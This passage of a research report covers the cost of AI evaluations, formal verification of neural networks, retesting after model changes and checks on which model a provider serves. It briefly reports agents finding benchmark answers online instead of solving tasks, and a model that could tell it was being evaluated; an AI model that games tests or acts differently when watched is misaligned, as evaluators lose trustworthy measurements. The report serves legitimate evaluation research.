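Publishing everything also makes it easier for models to look up answers. In eight cases, agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found the correct answer online, in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper, instead of working it out. Complete logs with solutions would give later models more answers to find, so evaluators have good reason to keep some tests private, but then others can't reuse the results. A shared result is also useful only for the same model in the same scaffold, and an auditor who doubts a developer's numbers has to run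 the test again anyway.

### Who can afford to test

None of the benchmark costs in this record is large for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, eight repeats of the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard would equal a little over four minutes of spending, and running the Artificial Analysis index on Claude Fable 5 would equal less than five seconds. Cottier's figure of millions of dollars a year would equal about an hour. Developers also pay their own running costs instead of the list price.

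Cost limits developers only when they want to rule out very rare failures in long agent runs. At Kimi K3's prices, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate could cost $45 million, about ten hours of Anthropic's compute spending. A developer could pay that for an important model. Ruling out a one-in-100-million failure rate would cost up to $4.5 billion, nearly half the company's compute spending for the quarter, and no developer is likely to pay that for each new version.

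Outside evaluators reach their budget limits much sooner. A single run of the Artificial Analysis index costs at most a few thousand dollars for the models in Taboga's comparison, which a funded research group can afford. Comparing six agents on PaperBench with three repeats each would cost about $170,000. Hugging Face argues that money now limits academics, journalists and even government institutes before technical problems do. That is plausible for universities but less clear for governments, whose budgets differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues think the expense has helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis take over much of the evaluation work, and these firms publish only part of their data.

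Short tests are an exception. Checking Kimi K3's short answers for one-in-a-million failures costs about $22,500, so a well-funded outsider could do it if they had realistic prompts and a reliable way to grade the replies. For these tests, access to real conversations is a bigger obstacle than money.

Kapoor and colleagues had grants from several foundations and free API credits from OpenAI, whose models they were testing, but they still did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark. They estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined, and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Evaluators with similar budgets tend to leave out the most expensive models. If Cottier is right, the abilities of those models will soon become cheap.

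## Proving properties of a network instead of testing it

If a network passes every test, the results only put an upper limit on its failure rate, no matter how many tests were run. A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, so it rules out a one-in-a-billion failure as firmly as a common one. It also holds against attackers whose inputs lie in the set. The computation a proof requires depends on the network, the set and the property, not on how rare the failure is.

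Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, no failures in that many encounters would put the failure rate below two in a million for encounters like the simulated ones. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give wrong advice in a small region between the simulated points.

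### A small proof by hand

Most research on verification concerns a property called local robustness. Take an input *x*<sub>0</sub> that the network classifies correctly, and let *f*(*x*) be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival. The task is to prove that

$$f(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on the right means that no input number changes by more than *ε*. For a picture, *ε* might be 1/255 of the brightness range, a change nobody would notice.

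The difficulty comes from the activation functions that a network applies after each weighted sum. The simplest is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Here is a toy network with two inputs and three ReLU units:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x+y), \quad b = \text{ReLU}(x-y), \quad c = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad f = 1.5 - c$$

Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be the point (0, 0) and *ε* be 1, so that *x* and *y* can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

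Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least compute, tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity through the network. The sum *x* + *y* lies between −2 and 2, so *a* lies between 0 and 2, and so does *b*. These bounds are exact, but adding them puts *a* + *b* between 0 and 4, when its true maximum is 2. *a* reaches 2 only when *y* = 1, and *b* only when *y* = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The method overestimates the sum because it treats *a* and *b* as independent, although they depend on the same inputs.

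| Quantity | By intervals | True range | Width compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1× |
| *a* + *b* | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 2× |
| *c* | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 3× |
| *f* | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3× |

The property is true because *f* never falls below 0.5, but the interval method can't prove it. In a network with dozens of layers, the bounds can loosen until they are useless.

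A developer can train a network to keep its intervals tight. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks this way in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* and obtained the best verified accuracy of the time on several small image collections. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the bounds of a newly initialised deep linear network (one without activation functions) get looser as it gets wider and deeper. Training for tight intervals reverses this, but it restricts the weights so strongly that the network fits its data less well and loses ordinary accuracy.

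### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU unit is just one of two straight lines, depending on the sign of its input. If the bounds settle the sign, the unit is harmless. If they don't, an exact method may have to consider both cases, and every further undecided unit doubles the number of combinations. The toy network has at most eight. A network with 300 undecided units has

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

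Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but every known algorithm that can always find one or rule one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, which together replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. One property concerned the score for "no turn" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex, the researchers' solver, proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four.

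That is slow, but much faster than checking 10<sup>90</sup> cases would be. Reluplex postpones splitting a unit into two cases for as long as it can, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. At one test point, proving robustness took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1.

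The solver also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading tools today combine better bounds with selective splitting. They descend from CROWN, a method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

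$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the network until it has a bound on *f* that depends only on the inputs. This bound is linear, so its minimum over a box of inputs is easy to find.

In the toy network, *l* = −2 and *u* = 2 for the first two units, so *a* ≤ (*x* + *y*)/2 + 1 and *b* ≤ (*x* − *y*)/2 + 1. When the verifier adds these, *y* cancels:

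$$a + b \le x + 2 \le 3$$

Intervals gave 4. The new bound means that *c* is at most 2 and *f* is at least −0.5, which is closer but still not a proof. The verifier now branches on the sign of *x* + *y*:

- If *x* + *y* is negative, *a* is zero and *b* is at most 2. Then *f* is at least 0.5, and this region is finished.
- If *x* + *y* is zero or positive, *a* equals *x* + *y* exactly, but the bound on *a* + *b* is still 3. The verifier has to split this region again, on the sign of *x* − *y*.
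  - If *x* − *y* is negative, *b* is zero and *a* is at most 2, so *f* is at least 0.5.
  - Otherwise *a* + *b* is exactly 2*x*, which is at most 2, and *f* is again at least 0.5.

That completes the proof with three regions instead of eight, and the verifier did not have to split the third unit. If a region had contained a real counterexample, further splitting would eventually have revealed it.

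*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made this much faster. Earlier branch-and-bound tools usually solved a linear program for each region, which is hard to do on graphics chips. Bounds like CROWN's take little compute and run well on such chips, but they can't include the condition that defines a region, such as *x* + *y* ≥ 0. Beta-CROWN adds that condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, *β*, and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes *α*. A bad choice of either loosens the bound but doesn't make it wrong. On standard tests, Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than the tools based on linear programs.

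### What the tools can verify now

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run them all on rented machines that cost the same. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN, the tool built on the methods above, won that year's competition, in which seven tools finished.

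It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Time limit per case | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
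|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

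Nearly a third of the cases come from the tiny sentence classifiers, which makes the 94% look better than it should. Parameter count also predicts difficulty poorly. The winner proved every case on VGG-16, which is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer. Some of those cases let only a single pixel change, which presumably leaves few units undecided. The vision transformer benchmark lets every pixel change, and its designers removed the cases that a simple method could already prove.

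Changing the network while keeping the same task is a better test of the effect of size. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on each one with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On one task, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered the share of images with a proven correct answer from 66% to 60%. The share that reached the time limit without an answer rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Across six networks, these timeouts used more than 830 hours of computing.

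A reported proof may also be wrong, because verifiers are programs and have bugs. One 2026 entrant, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than the winner did. However, that benchmark contains almost no cases with known counterexamples, so it would not expose false proofs, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere. Rounding is another problem, since many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

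### Transformers and language models

Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 37 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Besides their size, large language models are hard to verify because all current ones are transformers or close relatives, and attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and use a simpler normalisation step in place of the usual one.

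Several 2026 papers try to tighten the bounds for transformers, including *Vertex-Softmax*, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passes sets of inputs through BERT-tiny and models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It aims to prove statements about individual attention heads, such as which token a head attends to most, for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. When the neighbourhood was a small ball, the usual choice, the bounds for two heads were too loose to tell them apart even at a radius of 0.002, but the method could distinguish them using a set shaped to fit paraphrases of the same sentence.

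*BlockCert* (2025) works with a larger language model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces each block of layers with a simplified version, bounds the error of each replacement, and combines the bounds with a theorem whose proof a computer has checked:

$$\text{total error} \;\le\; \sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

Here *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is the error that block *i* introduces, and *L*<sub>*j*</sub> is the largest factor by which block *j* can magnify a difference in its input. The product of these factors loosens the bound, as in the toy example. If every *L* were 2 in a model with 22 blocks, an error in the first block could grow about two million times. If every *L* were at most 1, the errors would at most add up. *BlockCert* assumes that every *L* is at most 1 because it cannot prove this for real transformers, and it measures the errors on sample inputs.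 It therefore claims no guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes avoiding bounds by relating transformers to automata, which are simpler machines that computer scientists know how to analyse. The approach is so far theoretical.

Choosing the set of inputs to verify is also harder for text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. One solution comes from the competition's sentence classifiers. Their designers took sentences from two safety-relevant collections, including one of users asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generated paraphrases. They used a language model to turn each paraphrase into 30 numbers, then found the smallest box containing the results. The verifier has to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

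The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Both results are hard to interpret, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proofs also did not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Randomised smoothing

Bounding a network's insides gets harder as the network grows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a guarantee that never looks inside, so it works for networks of any size and design. Take any classifier, add random noise to the input many times, and answer with the class that it chooses most often. If the favourite class wins with probability *p*<sub>*A*</sub> and the runner-up with probability *p*<sub>*B*</sub>, no change shorter than

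$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The reason is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the new cloud overlaps the old one too much for the vote to flip.

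Nobody can compute *p*<sub>*A*</sub> exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling, and the rule of three applies again. If the network assigns all *n* noisy copies the same class, *p*<sub>*A*</sub> is at least 1 − 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The certified radius is then about 2.7*σ* with 1,000 copies and about 4.0*σ* with 100,000, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by less than half. But because the evaluator generates the noise, the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, which is rarely true of test prompts.

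On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method gave the correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67% when no guarantee was required. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44% because stronger noise also hides what is in the picture. These radii cover only small changes to an image. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range each.

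The price of the guarantee grows only in proportion to the cost of running the model. With short answers from Kimi K3 at 0.75 cents each, 100,000 samples cost $750 for one prompt. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which a developer would have to deploy in place of the original and run many times for every use. The method also assumes a fixed list of classes to vote on and an input to which one can add noise, and written answers to written prompts have neither. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and a series of negative results about the method.

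### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

If researchers know how a network works, they may be able to prove things about it without checking inputs one by one. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. If the numbers run from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs of four numbers, which a computer can test in full, but about 10<sup>36</sup> inputs of 20 numbers, which is too many to test.

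Suppose the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it. A proof could check, for each pair of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention. That takes 4,096 comparisons, however long the list is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. The better the explanation, the higher the bound and the less computation the program needs. If the explanation is wrong, the bound still holds but is weak.

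The experiments supported this, but only for one-layer, attention-only networks. The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, which are irregularities in the trained weights that no explanation accounts for. These may hardly matter in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst case of each one, and the worst cases compound. One suggested remedy is to assume typical errors instead, but that would give up the guarantee.

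There is far more to explain in a language model, and researchers have become less ambitious about explaining it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, described its move from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team at Anthropic now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, such as tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

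A compact proof can give some bound from a partial account of how the network works. But errors compound in the parts left out, so a proof about a large language model would probably need a nearly complete account. Partial understanding is more useful for improving tests. Nanda's first example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated, which more test runs would not have settled.

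### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think powerful AI should not be deployed without a proof of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue that society already demands strong evidence of safety for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. They want developers to have to show that a system is safe if its risk is above some level. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in that model.

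The argument about standards is strong. Butler and Finelli's work on aircraft software suggests that testing alone can't meet such standards, but that doesn't mean a proof is available.

One obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of a harmless answer. The same paragraph about drug doses can help a nurse and endanger a patient, so the text alone does not determine whether an answer is harmless. A developer could define "harmless" as whatever a trained classifier accepts, but then the proof would show only that the classifier accepts the model's answers, and the classifier is another network that can fail. Some properties are easy to state, such as "the agent never sends money to an account that is not on this list", but ordinary software around the model can enforce these by blocking the action, without any proof about the network.

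Even experts on a narrow system can get a specification wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "no turn" never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are built to favour their previous advice.

The other obstacle is the need for a model of the world. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that the networks give. They left to future work the question of whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid collisions, which also depends on sensors, pilots and weather. Modelling the sky around two aircraft is at least conceivable, but a model for a chatbot would have to cover what millions of readers do with its answers.

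In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark accepts that verifying large networks may be the wrong goal. He gives the example of an expert who invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket. People would ask for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than put the expert in the cockpit. Similarly, AI could write ordinary programs with proofs of correctness, and people could deploy those instead of the network. His group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal.

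Proving properties of a program is the most practical version of the idea, because people chose the program's structure and a proof can follow it. This suits controllers, protocols and other software with a clear job. It offers much less for conversation, research or open-ended office work, where developers use neural networks because nobody knows how to write the program. Developers could instead verify a small network that screens the inputs to a large one, a use suggested for the sentence classifiers. The proof would cover only the filter, and the large model would still need testing.

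### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which could change how much work verification takes. AI has already reduced the work of building verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 cases to the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. By comparison, α,β-CROWN took several universities years of research. AI can also write specifications and proofs about ordinary code, which makes Tegmark's route more realistic. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program can check the proof.

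Skill at mathematics helps less with proving properties of large networks. NP-completeness applies to an AI prover as much as to any other algorithm. A famous theorem has a proof short enough to write down because there is some reason why it is true. A statement about trillions of trained parameters may be true only because a vast number of small effects happen to stay within bounds, in which case every proof may be enormous. AI could change this if it found the explanations that short proofs need. Human researchers have mostly stopped looking for complete explanations, and no one has yet demonstrated that AI can find them for a large model.

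Many properties that people care about cannot be proved because they are false. A language model assigns some probability to every possible next token, so it can produce any text unless the software removes the unlikely tokens. Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly and found harmful answers that single tries had missed. No prover can show that such answers never occur. A useful theorem would limit how often they occur, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to provide rigorous limits of this kind. It points out that existing methods for rare behaviours give estimates with no guarantee of their accuracy. A guaranteed limit would still require a definition of the bad event and a distribution of prompts, which are two of the problems that already make testing hard.

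## Testing again after each change, and checking which model is being served

A test result applies to one set of parameters running in one configuration. The configuration includes the numerical precision, the tools, the scaffold, the token budget and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation). Developers and customers keep changing these after the tests, and any change can alter how often the model fails.

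### How far behaviour can shift

A new version can do worse than the old one, as GPT-5.1 did on extremist content and newer models did on some of AISI's tasks. Version numbers don't show how much a model has changed. Li's questions about obscure facts give outsiders some evidence, because models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers, while a model retrained from scratch gives different ones.

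Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, affects more than the task it is meant for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples of computer code, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. After only 42 small training steps, a statistical test could tell the two models apart more than half the time. A detectable change isn't necessarily harmful, but Angell and colleagues showed with their altered models that refusals can be fragile.

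Providers often quantize models, storing parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on Wikipedia text at 16-bit precision and in two common 8-bit formats. The 8-bit versions had the same most probable next token as the 16-bit version at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions. Their scores on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, but if the disagreements were independent, 95.5% agreement would leave only 1% of 100-token replies the same word for word.

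Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. Solberg built another, integer-only version of each model. The integer-only Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points lower than the original on 1,319 mathematics problems. It failed 54 problems that the original solved and solved 31 that the original failed. It also began 527 answers in a step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 for the original and 324 for one of the ordinary 8-bit formats.

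The evidence on system prompts is more indirect. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can make a harmful answer far more likely, so a new system prompt may do the same for every request. A new tool can make a new kind of misbehaviour possible, such as GPT-5.1's use of its web browser as a calculator.

Scaffolds and token budgets change both what an agent can do and what it costs. In Exgentic's $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold, according to Hugging Face. A larger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold in AISI's cyber tests.

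A model's behaviour can vary even when nobody deliberately changes it. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the most probable token was always chosen. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts.

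### What versions do to the bill

EleutherAI, a research group, trained 16 small language models called Pythia and published 154 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of each, making 2,464 versions to evaluate. Perlitz and colleagues, whom Hugging Face quotes, noted that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than the original training.

The arithmetic explains why. Evaluating 154 checkpoints on *t* tokens each takes 154 × 2*Nt* FLOP, and training takes 6*ND*. The two are equal when

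$$t = \frac{6D}{2 \times 154} \approx \frac{D}{51}$$

so testing takes more arithmetic than training once each evaluation uses about a fiftieth as many tokens as training did. In chip time, testing can overtake training sooner, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. According to IBM Research, running its 13-billion-parameter Granite model through the HELM suite can take as many as 1,000 chip-hours. For 154 checkpoints, that would be 154,000 chip-hours. Training a model of that size on 300 billion tokens would take about 16,000 hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, or perhaps 50,000 on older chips.

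Frontier developers release far fewer versions, but each one is expensive to test. OpenAI released at least five numbered versions in 2026, or about one every two months, not counting smaller variants such as GPT-5.6 Luna. AISI tested three of them (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), Li estimated the size of GPT-5.5, and Taboga compared the cost of testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

An evaluator who tests five versions at five reasoning settings, in three scaffolds and with two system prompts, has 150 configurations to test. Running a $3,400 suite once on each would cost $510,000. Ruling out one-in-a-million failures in long agent runs could cost up to $45 million per version, or $225 million for all five, even if the evaluator tested only one configuration of each. In practice, evaluators test a few configurations and assume the results hold for the others.

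### Which results carry over

A simple inequality shows when that assumption is safe for a failure rate. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between the old and new models' behaviour, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of outcomes. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \delta$$

If the parameters, software and inputs are the same, *δ* is close to zero and the old result still applies. Otherwise an evaluator has to measure *δ*, which takes about as many samples as measuring the failure rate. Suppose the evaluator compares 250 replies from each version and sees nothing unusual. By the rule of three, up to 1.2% of the new version's replies could still be of a kind that the old one never gave. Even if the old version had passed three million tests without a failure, which supports a bound of one in a million on its failure rate, the bound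 for the new version would be about 1.2%, or about 12,000 times weaker.

Capability results carry over more easily, but only in one direction. If a model completed a dangerous task, it is prudent to assume that its successor can too, since a mistaken assumption would only lead to some unnecessary caution. If a model failed at a task with a large token budget and many tools, it will probably also fail with a smaller budget and fewer tools. But a model that failed with a small budget and few tools may succeed with more, as AISI's time horizons show. Refusals and other safety behaviour have no such direction, so there is a good case for repeating those tests after any change to the parameters or the system prompt.

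Retesting a model after an ordinary change can be much cheaper than the first test if both versions get the same inputs. In Solberg's Wikipedia test, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5.151 at 16 bits and 5.186 in one of the 8-bit formats. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.33, mostly because some passages are harder than others, so the difference of 0.035 looks like noise. When Solberg compared the two versions passage by passage, the difficulty of the passages cancelled out, and the 8-bit version's perplexity was clearly higher, by 0.6–0.8%. An evaluator could run a small set of tests on both the old and new versions at every release, and repeat the full suite if the results change. This would catch broad shifts but miss a new rare failure.

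### Comparing samples of text

Even a thorough test of one model is little help in judging a service that runs a different one. A user who requests a model by name cannot directly check which model produced the response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user.

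Gao and colleagues treat the question as a comparison of two samples of text. They run the published weights themselves to get reference replies, send the same prompts to the provider, and count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. Let *k* be that count, *y* and *y′* two reference replies, and *z* and *z′* two replies from the provider. The distance between the two models is then the average over all prompts of

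$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

If the provider runs the reference model, mixed pairs match as often as pairs from the same source, and the distance is zero. For example, if pairs from the same source match at 20 positions on average but mixed pairs match at 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10.

With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It nearly always detected when a model had been replaced by an unrelated one, but when one Llama model replaced another, it detected the change only about three quarters of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

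In the summer of 2024, the researchers used their test to audit 31 endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies served four Llama models. Eleven of them differed from Meta's published weights at either 32- or 16-bit precision. Each audit used 200–250 replies and cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, but according to the paper, the researchers shared no results with any provider before publication.

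A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse. On coding problems, differences in distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. The market may also have changed since 2024, but the incentive to save money remains. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that companies that route requests among many providers acknowledge that precision differs among them. It proposes an even cheaper fingerprint, based on how often a model gives each possible one-token answer to trivial prompts.

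Outsiders don have access to a closed model's weights, so they can't run it themselves. They can save replies from the day of the safety test and compare later replies with them. This shows whether the service has changed since the test, but not whether it was running the advertised model then. Small changes in precision are also hard to detect from text. Li cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that statistical tests on text fail to detect quantization about half the time.

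### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A verifier who has the weights can recompute individual replies. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a shared seed, a number that determines all the random choices in generating a reply. Software can sample a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same noise and can calculate how far the provider's token *c* falls short of the verifier's own choice *v*:

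$$(\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

Here *ℓ* is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Chips round numbers differently, but more than 98% of tokens still match exactly when the provider is honest. A provider who uses the wrong parameters produces more and larger gaps.

About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. When only the cache used lower precision, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The simplest version of the method failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for one mixture-of-experts model when honest providers used different chips, because the differences in rounding error between chips were as large as the effect of the wrong temperature.

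The verifier doesn't have to recompute everything. If it rechecks a random 1% of replies and the provider has altered 300 of them, the chance that at least one altered reply is in the sample is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 95\%$$

By the rule of three, a sampling rate of *s* gives a 95% chance of detection once about 3/*s* replies have been altered, however many unaltered replies there are. At a 1% rate, that is 300 replies. A provider who quantizes a model to save money would alter far more than that, so spot checks are a good way to catch this kind of change. They would probably miss an attack on one person, because a single altered reply has only a 1% chance of being sampled.

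The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every altered reply it rechecks. If it recognises only half, the provider can alter 600 replies before the chance of detection reaches 95%. For a service with two billion replies a day, the verifier would recheck 20 million, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 200,000 false alarms a day. Verifiers can reduce these by pooling the scores of many replies, but this works only for faults that affect many replies. The provider also must not know in advance which replies the verifier will choose.

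Rechecking adds little computation, because the model only has to read each reply, typically with three to five times the throughput of writing it. Rechecking 1% of replies therefore adds about 0.2–0.3% to the cost of serving them. This share stays about the same as models grow, because the compute needed for both reading and writing depends on the number of active parameters. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the verifier must host the entire model. For a closed model, the developer would also have to trust the verifier with the weights.

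Fingerprints of activations, the values inside the network, need fewer tokens. For each token, the provider multiplies thousands of activations by a random matrix to get a short list of numbers, and the verifier does the same. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens this way. The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate the reply some other way and then run the right model over it, but paying for that run would cancel much of the saving.

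### Proofs that a reply came from the model

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone without the weights check that a reply came from a particular model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, the provider expresses the whole computation as equations between integers and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. Much of a neural network's computation consists of sums of products, which suit a method called sumcheck. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that sumcheck reduces a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms to *n* short rounds, in each of which the verifier sends a random challenge. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, but the prover still has to work through all the terms.

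The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For 16,384 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers, or 18 per parameter. Most provers need exact integer arithmetic, which AI chips perform much less efficiently than the low-precision multiplication they are built for.

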